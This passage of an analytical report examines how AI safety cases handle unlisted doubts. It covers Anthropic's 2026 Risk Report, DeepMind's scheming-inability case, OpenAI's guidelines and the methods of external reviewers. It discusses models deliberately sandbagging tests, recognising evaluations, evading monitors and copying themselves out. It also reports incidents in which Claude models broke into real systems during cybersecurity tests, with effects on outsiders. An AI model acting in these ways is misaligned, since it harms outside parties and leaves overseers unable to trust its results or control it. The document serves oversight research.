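(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

The most serious difficulty is that the inputs are guesses. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar complaint about AI risk by noting that the engineers who worried about the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either. People have to work with rough estimates when doing nothing is also a choice.

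That is a fair reason to make the estimates, but not to trust the result to within a factor of ten. The formula is more useful for limiting what a developer can credibly claim. A developer who can defend neither a flaw rate below 1% nor a chance of harm below 1% if there is a flaw should not claim a total risk much below one in 10,000, however good the test results are.

### A limit that covers only the listed doubts

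Bloomfield and Rushby's limit on the chance that the top claim is false might appear to cover unknown failures. The limit is the sum of three terms: gaps in the reasoning, doubts about evidence and doubts about individual steps. If these are 1%, 2% and 1%, the limit is 4%. Bloomfield and Rushby derive it from the same rule of probability that Ord and colleagues use. They avoid estimating what happens if the argument is wrong by assuming that any flaw makes the top claim false. This makes the limit pessimistic about every doubt it includes, so the true figure may be much lower.

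But the team gets the 1% for gaps in the reasoning by adding up the gaps it has listed. Bloomfield and Rushby say this works "if we have correctly identified all residual doubts". Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a gap that nobody has noticed. The limit should then be 14%, but the team will still report 4%. A team that searches less thoroughly will list fewer doubts and report a lower figure.

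### What can a record without failures show?

Operating a system can reveal faults that nobody listed. Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula for the chance that a system gets through *n* uses without a dangerous failure:

P(no failure in *n* uses) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Here *c* is the confidence that the system has no dangerous fault, and *q* is the chance that a fault, if there is one, causes a failure on any given use. Suppose a team has 90% confidence that there is no dangerous fault, and that a fault would strike once in 1,000 uses. Over 1,000 uses:

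0.9 + (0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) = 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.37) ≈ 0.94

Over 10,000 uses, a dangerous fault would almost certainly cause a dangerous failure, so the result drops to 90%. It never goes lower, because a system without a dangerous fault can run forever without a dangerous failure. The formula is useful for unlisted failures because the team doesn't need to know what the fault might be.

Bloomfield and Rushby use it to explain how anyone can justify flying on a new type of aircraft. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all the aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft may make up to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so engineers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take about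 115,000 years. If all people know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance of it running that long again without failing is only about 50%.

Confidence from the safety case makes the task much easier, but somebody still needs a value for *q*. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids having to choose one by using whichever value gives the worst prediction. Suppose the team has 90% confidence that there is no dangerous fault, and the system has completed 100 uses without a failure. A fault that strikes every other use would have shown up by now, and one that strikes once in a billion uses is unlikely to matter soon. For the next 1,000 uses, the worst case is a fault that strikes about once in 400. It had a 78% chance of staying hidden so far, and has a 92% chance of striking in the next 1,000 uses. Applying the method to longer and shorter periods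 gives:

| Further uses after 100 without a failure | Worst-case chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% |

A safety record is most useful for predictions that do not go far beyond it. About 1,000 test flights can justify flying a few aircraft for six months, but not confidence in a billion flights. If nothing goes wrong, the longer record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months. Engineers call this bootstrapping. It still leaves some risk, because regulators who approve ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each should expect about one of them to have a dangerous fault.

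### Does this work for AI?

The calculation assumes that each use is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, and that somebody notices every failure. All of these assumptions can be false for AI systems.

When a system changes, earlier evidence of its safety may no longer fully apply. Research on self-driving cars offers a partial solution. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a car moving to a setting with fewer adverse scenarios (9% instead of 14%). An assessor starts with 80% confidence that the car is safe enough and 90% confidence that the new setting is no worse than the old one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence that the car is safe enough is 84%. Another 1,000 from the old setting would raise it to 90%, but further scenarios from that setting would add very little.

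A developer could make a similar argument about a new version of a model, but would need reason to believe that the new version is no worse in the respect that matters. A model that is better on average may also be better at devising cyberattacks. Evidence about safeguards can also go out of date when the model changes, even if the safeguards stay the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that when the machine-learning part of a car changes, so do the failures that its separate safety system has to handle.

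A model may behave differently when it is being tested. In a staged experiment, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet deliberately did worse on a test. If a model can tell when somebody is testing it, 100,000 successful tests may be no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Tests that are similar in more ordinary ways are also a problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when tests may be correlated, a long run without failures can eventually *reduce* an assessor's worst-case confidence. One explanation is that the assessor would also expect an unbroken run if every test was much the same. The problem disappears if the system may have no faults at all, which is believable for a simple nuclear protection system but not for a general-purpose model, unless the developer defines "fault" very narrowly.

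Real use is better evidence than tests, but a model that is waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave could behave well a million times first. Conservative Bayesian inference does not cover this possibility, because it uses a worst-case assumption about how high the chance of failure is but does not allow for that chance to rise suddenly.

Some failures may go unnoticed. If monitoring catches only one failure in ten, 1,000 uses without a reported failure provide only about as much evidence as 100 uses with perfect monitoring. For someone who starts out 90% confident that the system will never fail, the worst-case chance of getting through another 1,000 uses without a failure is then 93%, compared with 97% if monitoring caught every failure.

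Running a model without failures can raise confidence that it doesn't have frequent, visible ones, as long as the model stays the same. It gives much less reassurance about rare failures that the model or an attacker has a reason to hide.

### Keeping some doubt in reserve

The simplest response is to set aside part of the total for unknown failures. Bloomfield and Rushby let a team add a residual doubt for "a missing or unknown subcase" and either ignore it or give it a number. They allow a team to ignore a doubt only if it can show that the risk is negligible, which nobody can do for a subcase they cannot describe, so the team should give it a number.

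Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough guide to how much probability to reserve for unlisted failures. If an event has happened *k* times in *n* trials, the rule puts its chance next time at (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2). A developer whose last five releases produced no serious failure outside the safety case's list would reserve 1/7, or 14%. After 50 such releases, it would reserve about 2%. If the developer would be 95% confident after allowing for the listed doubts alone, reserving 14% would lower that to about 82%.

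The rule treats all releases as alike, but each new model is usually more capable than the last, so the result is more useful as a starting point than as a final answer. The reserve already covers doubt about whether the list is complete, so a separate allowance for that would count the same doubt twice. Someone outside the team should set the reserve, because the team could otherwise choose whatever figure lets its case pass.

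Strigini (2023), in a talk on improving such arguments, recommends stating how confident one is in the argument itself and adding backup arguments for more modest claims. Ord and colleagues admire a similar approach by the physicists Giddings and Mangano, who first argued that any black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, the black hole would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged black holes are harmless. If that was wrong too, either it would grow too slowly to matter, or similar black holes would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

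An AI developer could argue that a model is too weak to help with an attack, that safeguards would stop it from helping if it were capable, and that a quick shutdown would limit the damage if the safeguards failed. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.1%. But a model that is much stronger than expected may also be better at getting around the safeguards. If the second and third arguments each have a 50% chance of being wrong once the ones before them are wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 2.5%.

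### Narrower claims with an expiry date

Narrowing the claim can rule out failures nobody has listed. If a model has no internet access, the developer can leave out every harm that requires access, including harms nobody has imagined. Limiting the claim to 500 known users or a single task works the same way. The developer then has to enforce the limit, and a customer may want the use it excludes.

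A claim can also become false after the developer makes it, even if the model doesn't change. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding "contextual doubt" to Bloomfield and Rushby's three kinds of doubt, to cover outside circumstances that affect safety but that the developer does not control. For example, an argument that relies on the model lacking one skill could fail if a criminal group released a tool that supplies it.

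Once somebody has written such a doubt down, it looks much like an ordinary doubt about an assumption. The separate category is still useful, because it reminds the team that the assumption needs checking again later. The team can turn each contextual doubt into an expiry condition. The seven-day case might lapse when any of these things happens:

- The developer releases a new version of the model or gives it new tools.
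- Someone steals or publishes a copy of the model.
- An attack takes more than a day to detect.
- Six months pass.

The fixed date matters because the other conditions work only if the team has thought of the right events and notices them.

Bootstrapping also suggests a limit on use. In the example with 90% confidence, a system that has completed some number of uses has at least a 97% chance of completing the same number again. A board satisfied with 97% could approve that many more and then review the case. Each approval would double the total, so ten would take it from 1,000 uses to about a million. But a popular chatbot might have a million conversations in a few minutes, and hardly any of them would involve someone attempting a cyberattack. The board should count only the uses in which the feared failure could have happened.

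### Monitoring for harms nobody can describe

Monitoring works well for failures that somebody has described. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an aircraft that sometimes has to switch off its machine-learning vision system while taxiing. The safety case starts with an estimate of how often the switch-off works. Once the aircraft is in service, the operator counts successes and failures, updates the estimate and recalculates the overall risk.

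An operator cannot count failures to detect something if nobody knows what it looks like or whether it has happened. Barrett and colleagues ran into this problem with the seven-day argument, where accepting a doubt about the monitoring meant estimating the risk from attacks that nobody could foresee. They think it may also arise with other kinds of harm and argument.

More monitoring reduces the doubt about unknown attacks, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody knows what share of those attacks it would catch. A team can run rehearsals with attacks that only the organisers know about, but these only show how well the monitors handle the kinds of surprise the organisers can invent.

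Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause. They do not develop the idea, but Ord and colleagues' formula shows why it could help. Resilience lowers the chance of harm if the argument is wrong. In the one-in-a-million example, cutting that chance from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total risk about ninefold, even if nobody finds the flaw.

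A bank that lets an AI agent make payments could cap them at $10,000 a day, delay each one by 24 hours and keep the ability to reverse it. The bank could then limit its direct losses without knowing whether the cause would be a bug, a criminal or the agent's own plan. The claim that the cap works could itself be wrong, but engineers can test it much more easily than they can test whether they have thought of every kind of fraud.

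Responding to failures after they appear works best for harm that is slow, reversible or easy to limit. If a model has already explained to someone how to make a dangerous pathogen, shutting the model down won't take the explanation back.

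## How do AI developers weigh these doubts in their published cases?

AI developers have begun to publish structured arguments about their own models. These show which doubts a company names, how likely it thinks they are and what it accepts when a real product is at stake. Three documents make a useful comparison:

- Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, assesses the company's most capable models at the time. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, makes eight claims.
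- Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is an inability argument. Its top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.
- OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, gives early guidelines for what future safety cases should contain.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Assessment of models already in use | Argument that one model is too weak to scheme successfully | Guidelines for future cases |
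| Doubts named | Four limitations, and harm by a route not on the list | Several defeaters | New complexity at each level of capability, and past incidents |
| How plausibility is expressed | Graded words such as "somewhat unlikely" | Flat claims, with no estimates for the defeaters | In general terms |
| What the company accepts | A risk that it rates as "low" | The defeaters, because the argument should hold for the near future | Documents that fall short of a full safety case for now |

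### The harm Anthropic has in mind

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased, slightly more capable model called Model 2, as of 15 July 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic worries that a model with this kind of access could tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later disaster more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research.

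Anthropic lists eight risk pathways, which fall into four pairs:

- **Undermining safety research:** the model holds back effort across many tasks (diffuse sandbagging), or sabotages particular projects.
- **Helping future misaligned models:** it hides backdoors in code, or poisons the data that will train its successors.
- **Escaping control:** it copies itself to outside computers, or keeps running unnoticed inside the company.
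- **Acting through other organisations:** it undermines research at other AI developers, or decisions in major governments.

### Eight graded claims

The argument about these pathways depends on distinguishing known misalignment, which is bad behaviour Anthropic has already seen in its models, from unknown misalignment, which is bad behaviour it has missed. It also depends on distinguishing pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. Covert capabilities are those a model would need to undermine oversight on purpose without being noticed.

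| Claim | Subject | Grade | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely | 9 |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | 3 |
| 3 | The models have unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely | 12 |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low | 2 |
| 5 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | 10 |
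| 6 | Safeguards prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely | Under 1 |
| 7 | The threat modelling | Sufficient | 2 |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low | Under 1 |

Anthropic spends about twelve pages on why severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and less than one on what would happen if that were wrong. Page counts are only a rough sign of effort, but they show what Anthropic thought it needed to explain most. This fits the grades, since Anthropic is not very confident that it could contain a model with this kind of misalignment and relies mainly on not having one.

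### How the claims are meant to combine

Anthropic divides the risk from the eight pathways by kind of misalignment. The risk from each kind is roughly a product of three factors:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × chance that safeguards fail to prevent the harm

The first six claims supply most of the factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Exists | Harm | Safeguards fail |
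|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, together with harm (Claim 4) | Low, together with existence (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Two more terms cover pathways not on the list (Claim 7) and deliberate engineering (Claim 8). Claim 1 has no term of its own in the formula, but several other claims depend on it.

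This is better than a list of reassuring findings. Anthropic concedes that its models are misaligned in some ways and argues about the consequences. Readers can also see which claim matters for which danger. For example, if Claim 6 were wrong, the risk from known misalignment would not change.

The formula does not by itself turn "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" into "low", however. Suppose that "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, so that they fail 40% of the time. The risk from pervasive misalignment then depends on what "very unlikely" means:

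- If it means 5%, the risk is 5% × 40% = 2%.
- If it means 0.1%, the risk is 0.1% × 40% = 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

Both readings are reasonable, since people interpret such phrases very differently. A board might accept a 1-in-2,500 chance of catastrophe, but it would be strange to call a 1-in-50 chance low.

### Four lines of support for one claim

Claim 3 has four sub-claims, each with a grade of its own. All of them are weaker than "very unlikely":

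- **Earlier models (unlikely).** Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways and saw no severe pervasive misalignment in them.
- **Deliberate attempts (somewhat unlikely).** Researchers have trained models to be pervasively misaligned on purpose. The bad behaviour was easy to spot, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would have such a strong effect. It is less sure of this since a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
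- **Training (somewhat unlikely).** If the training of these particular models had made them misaligned, some of the bad behaviour should have appeared during training.
- **Alignment assessment (unlikely).** Anthropic tested the models' behaviour, including whether they act differently when they suspect a test, and found no sign of it.

Weak lines of support can add up to a strong one if they are independent. To see how much this matters, let "unlikely" mean 20% and "somewhat unlikely" mean 35%. These figures are only for illustration. Starting from an even chance that the model is misaligned, the odds after each line are 0.25 (for 20%) or 0.54 (for 35%), and independent lines multiply:

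0.25 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.25 ≈ 0.018, or a probability of about 1.8%

That would deserve the words "very unlikely". If all four lines merely repeated the same evidence, the probability would stay at 20%.

The truth is probably in between, because at least two of the lines rely on Claim 1. A clean record for earlier models means little if those models could hide their misbehaviour, and the same is true of a clean assessment. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that Claim 1 is wrong, and that these two lines are then worthless. The other two leave a probability of about 22.5%. Overall:

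(0.8 × 1.8%) + (0.2 × 22.5%) ≈ 6%

About three quarters of that 6% comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is wrong. Another round of behavioural tests would barely reduce it, but better evidence about whether the models can hide things would reduce it more. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, since it puts Claim 1 first and spends nine pages on it.

Readers can also learn little from the grade for a single line of support unless they know how likely the company thought misalignment was before it considered that line. For someone who started at 20%, a line that led to 35% would be evidence that the model *is* misaligned.

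### Catching a model in the act

Claim 5 concerns Anthropic's ability to stop harm, and the company splits it by type of threat. For most reversible harm, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, that some would happen where the company is watching, that somebody would notice at least one of those, and that the company would then fix the problem.

If each of the four steps were 80% likely, the whole chain would hold only 41% of the time. The first step helps, though, because a company with only a 20% chance of noticing any one attempt would notice at least one of ten attempts about 89% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. But a model that had found one blind spot could use it ten times and be no more likely to be caught than if it had used it once.

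Diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does mediocre work, gets a separate sub-claim because it produces no obvious incident to notice. Anthropic admits that it is hard to detect, but accepts the doubt because it thinks that holding back effort is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that the company might still catch it. This reasoning is weaker if the model is doing safety research, where mediocre results could leave a more dangerous fault undiscovered in the next model.

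Anthropic also makes a sub-claim about threats that nobody could reverse, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, and again grades it "likely". It says safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe when customers use the model, but it considers a catastrophe less likely in that setting than inside the company.

The assessments of the eight individual pathways then take up about two pages in total. Anthropic used to put more weight on these assessments. Its October 2025 pilot found the evidence strongly reassuring about some pathways and less so about others (Anthropic, 2025). Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 named the mitigating factors for each pathway and estimated how strong each factor was, according to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks.

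General claims avoid repeating the same argument eight times. Estimates for each pathway show more clearly where the protection is weak, so a reader deciding which safeguard to improve would probably prefer them.

### The ninth pathway

Claim 7 is the side-claim that the list of pathways leaves out nothing important. Anthropic believes this mainly because its staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found these eight pathways. Anthropic also says it has a strong case for each pathway that the harm is unlikely or that it would catch the problem in time.

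The first reason, that no other pathway is known, is only as strong as the search for other pathways. The second doesn't show that the list is complete, because a company could have perfect defences against eight pathways and still be ruined by a ninth. Anthropic does at least give unlisted pathways their own term in the formula, so readers can see it and argue about its size, whereas many safety cases leave this doubt out of the calculation.

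The argument for Claim 8 is that it would be difficult to make a model misaligned on purpose without anyone noticing, and that few people would have a motive to cause a catastrophe. The first part seems stronger, because someone who planted a backdoor for a foreign government might want only influence over the model and cause a catastrophe without intending to.

### Are the limitations part of the grades?

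Anthropic also lists four limitations. Each is a defeater for a particular part of the argument:

| Limitation | What it mainly threatens |
|---|---|
| Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes | Claim 1, and everything that relies on it |
| Capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get bigger | The argument from earlier models |
| Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes | The alignment assessment |
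| Some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects | Claim 4 |

These doubts are well chosen because they are specific and concern the parts of the argument that matter most. Three of them could be true together, because a model that recognises tests can more easily hide both its abilities and its misbehaviour.

It is less clear how these limitations affect the result. The first is that Anthropic may have underestimated its models. If "unlikely" in Claim 1 already allows for this, the limitation explains the grade and adds no further risk. If the grade describes only what the tests showed, the limitation is an extra doubt, and the true risk is higher than the grade implies. Assurance 2.0 would settle the question by treating each limitation as a residual doubt with its own estimate of likelihood and impact.

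### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has published a series of overall ratings. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) came out in October and covered the models the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic followed it with the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) and, in April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

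| Date | Rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Very low |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Low |

The ratings are not strictly comparable because the threat model changed from "sabotage" in February to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" in August. Even so, the table shows how coarse the ratings are. The risk rose in April but was still rated "very low", so a reader who saw only the rating would have missed the increase. When Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, it wrote that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low".

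Anthropic's earlier report on Opus 4.6, from February, was more informative because it made the plausibility of serious harm depend on how people use the models. The rating ranged from "very unlikely" to "highly plausible", the latter if AI models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight, much as senior staff do. Readers can check which of these conditions is closer to the truth today, which they can't do with a bare "low". Model 2 already does a good deal of technical work at Anthropic, so the main question now is how much oversight it gets.

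In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praises Anthropic for disclosing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. The August report covers both absolute risk and marginal risk, the risk a company adds to what already exists. If only marginal risk counted, every developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models.

### What the incidents changed

The higher rating was due to a series of cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three cases. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

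On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests of Mythos 5. This time, the institute had allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, and that these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic acknowledged when it published the August report that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts.

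In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in earlier documents, so they count as known misalignment. The incidents therefore bear more on Claims 2 and 5 than on Claim 3. Faults that the company knew about affected other people's computers before anything stopped them, but nobody discovered a hidden malicious plan. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the safeguards that protect the public versions, so the incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use.

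The incidents also raise some doubt about Claim 7, because the first serious harm to outsiders came from a kind of behaviour that the list of eight pathways does not emphasise. None of the pathways describes a model that breaks into an unrelated organisation because it is trying too hard to pass a test. This does not refute the claim, since the pathways cover only catastrophes and these incidents were far from catastrophic.

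Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how a statement such as "we found no others" can be wrong. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company came across in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained a fourth incident, from January.

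The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as bad or worse.

The wider search gives much better evidence than the first that such incidents were rare. But it depends on Claude to report misbehaviour by Claude, so it is only as reliable as Claim 1. The original mistake was simply an incomplete list of places to look, which nobody noticed until an outside review gave the company a reason to go through its files again.

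Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, so another is due by about February 2027. METR has reviewed two parts of the August edition. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, covers the eight claims. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate threat, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. For that threat, Anthropic watches for a doubling of the pace of progress, a specific threshold that allows more precise disagreement than the word "unlikely" would. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

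### Google DeepMind's two branches

Google DeepMind's case is much shorter and has a different logic. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets it out, the argument has two branches:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and where it is running.
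2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both statements are true, the model cannot cause severe harm in this way. The developer does not have to prove that the model has good intentions, which nobody knows how to do.

Google DeepMind used very different evidence for the two branches. For the first, it relied on published arguments and an analogy with employees. Ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need the same level of skill. For the second, it tested the model on proxy tasks, which are manageable stand-ins for what a real schemer would have to do, and published the tests so that others could use them.

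The second branch has a useful safety margin because it fails only if the model has both stealth and situational awareness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests have underestimated each ability. If the two mistakes are unrelated, the chance that the model has both abilities is 1%. But the same flaw in the testing could easily hide both. If a mistake about one makes a mistake about the other 60% likely, the chance rises to 6%.

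Even so, the tests may not be where the greatest doubt lies. Give the first branch 80% confidence, again just for illustration, and add up the doubts:

| What the developer improves | Total doubt, at most |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% + 6% = 26% |
| The tests, until their doubt falls to 1% | 20% + 1% = 21% |
| The first branch, until its doubt is halved | 10% + 6% = 16% |

Better tests are easier to build than a better theory of what a model needs in order to scheme, so a team can end up improving the tests when the theory needs more work.

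The two branches also have to use the same standard. The first requires only "basic" situational awareness, while in the second the model lacks "sufficient" awareness. If "sufficient" means more than "basic", a model could fall between the two and the argument would not apply to it.

Another doubt applies only to tests of stealth, which a stealthy model might fail on purpose. The awareness tests offer some protection, because a model that does not realise it is being tested has no reason to hide anything. But a model could fail the awareness tests on purpose too. This was probably a remote possibility in 2025 for a model that was fairly weak in other respects, but it becomes more likely with each generation.

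Google DeepMind listed defeaters to its own argument but accepted them without giving estimates. It said only that the argument would hold for the near future and did not specify when that period would end. Readers would have known when to stop relying on the argument if the case had listed events that would invalidate it, such as a given score on the stealth tests. It is also unclear whether the case influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was only research.

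### What has become of inability arguments?

Developers can no longer argue that the most capable models are too weak to help with cyberattacks. Unlike earlier Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview, introduced in April 2026, could find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities by itself. The template of Goemans and colleagues relies on an inability argument of this kind, so it would need a different central argument for such a model.

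Developers still make inability arguments about scheming, but in a weaker form. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that the model was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. In the April update on Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to account for models' growing ability to subvert oversight. By August, it claimed only that its models were "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities. The February and August claims are worded too differently for a clean comparison, but the change is in the direction one would expect.

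The argument also no longer depends entirely on the inability claim. Google DeepMind's conclusion fails if the model turns out to be both stealthy and aware. Anthropic's does not necessarily fail if Claim 1 is wrong, because the model may still have no harmful goals and the safeguards may still work. But it would have much weaker support, since the evidence for both of those points depends partly on the model being unable to deceive its examiners.

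The trend is likely to continue because customers want a model that understands its situation and can work for hours without supervision. To meet that demand, developers are improving some of the abilities that would invalidate the argument.

### OpenAI's "north star"

OpenAI's guidelines apply earlier in a model's development. The company wants structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a model that already exists. Requiring documentation during training partly addresses that complaint. It also makes sense if a model can do damage before its release, as the incidents at Anthropic's testing partner suggest.

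It also makes the argument harder to write. Nobody can test the finished model yet, so the developer has to rely on earlier models, unfinished versions of the current one, and safeguards that should work however the model turns out. Confidence would start lower than in a case for release, and the developer would have to revise the case as training went on.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. That complexity is a defeater for any argument from past experience, including Anthropic's argument from its earlier models, and it closely resembles the limitation Anthropic acknowledges about sudden changes with scale. Anthropic treats this problem as one doubt about a conclusion it still draws, whereas OpenAI cites it as a reason the industry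 is not ready to write full safety cases.

Admitting that a document falls short of a safety case is better than calling it one. But if a full safety case is only an aspiration, with no deadline, a company could keep training more capable models based on documents that it openly says fall short, without ever having to say by how much.

The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Investigations can raise doubts that nobody had imagined. An incident is a defeater that has already come true at least once, so the developer doesn't need to debate whether it is plausible. The developer has to ask how often the same thing could happen, what else has the same cause and whether the fix works. However, incidents are a biased sample because a company can investigate only what it notices. Anthropic's missing transcripts show that even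 a company that is looking for incidents can overlook some.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes layers of protection from training to release, and how the company responds to and discloses incidents. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company then proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this somewhat weakened its competitive position.

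OpenAI wants the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. Anthropic's Claim 1 covers a similar subject, so two rival companies have independently put much the same doubt first. OpenAI's proposal leaves open where the first threshold would be and how a developer would pass the check.

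## How do reviewers judge whether the doubts considered are complete enough?

Reviewers can never confirm that a list of doubts is final. They can check how the developer made the list, and what happens when somebody else makes another one. A search for doubts is reasonably complete when:

- somebody has challenged every claim, piece of evidence and argument step
- people who search independently find little that is both new and serious
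- the developer has given a reason for every doubt it set aside
- a named person with the authority to decide has accepted the doubts that remain

A reviewer can check most of this from the developer's documents. An independent search for doubts takes extra work, but it is the best way to find those that nobody has written down.

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many doubts both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and software engineers use it for bugs. Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 doubts and another finds 15, and that 12 doubts are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the doubts there are, the total is:

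15 / 0.6 = 25

Together the two reviewers have found 23 doubts, so about two are missing. If their lists had only three doubts in common, the same calculation would give a total of 100, and they would have found 32 of them.

The estimate is usually too low, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious doubts and overlook the same obscure ones. It also ignores severity, so the two missing doubts could be the most serious ones. A small overlap is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap may only mean that the reviewers think alike.

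### Six people and four months of work

The most detailed public example is the April 2026 review of Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people each worked on it for about one day a week over three months, or about four person-months in total. They knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case before. They took these steps:

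1. They studied safety cases and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each person read the case alone and wrote down doubts.
3. The team examined the scope and logic of the argument.
4. It built a model of the system that the case was about.
5. It mapped risk pathways, the ways in which the system could cause severe harm.
6. Members weighed the evidence and tested the underlying theory in parallel.
7. The team wrote three counter-cases.

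The reviewers recommend that others use a different order and map the risk pathways themselves, first individually and then as a group, before looking at the developer's version. Somebody who has already read a list finds it harder to think of what it leaves out.

Taken together, the reviewers' notes from the second step already contained many of the team's final objections. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety work had spotted more. At the end of the project, the team went back to those notes and found four significant points that it had not developed. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, when a model might be able to do it partially. Any review team could reread its first notes with little effort to check for points it has left undeveloped.

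### Twenty doubts, ten of them new

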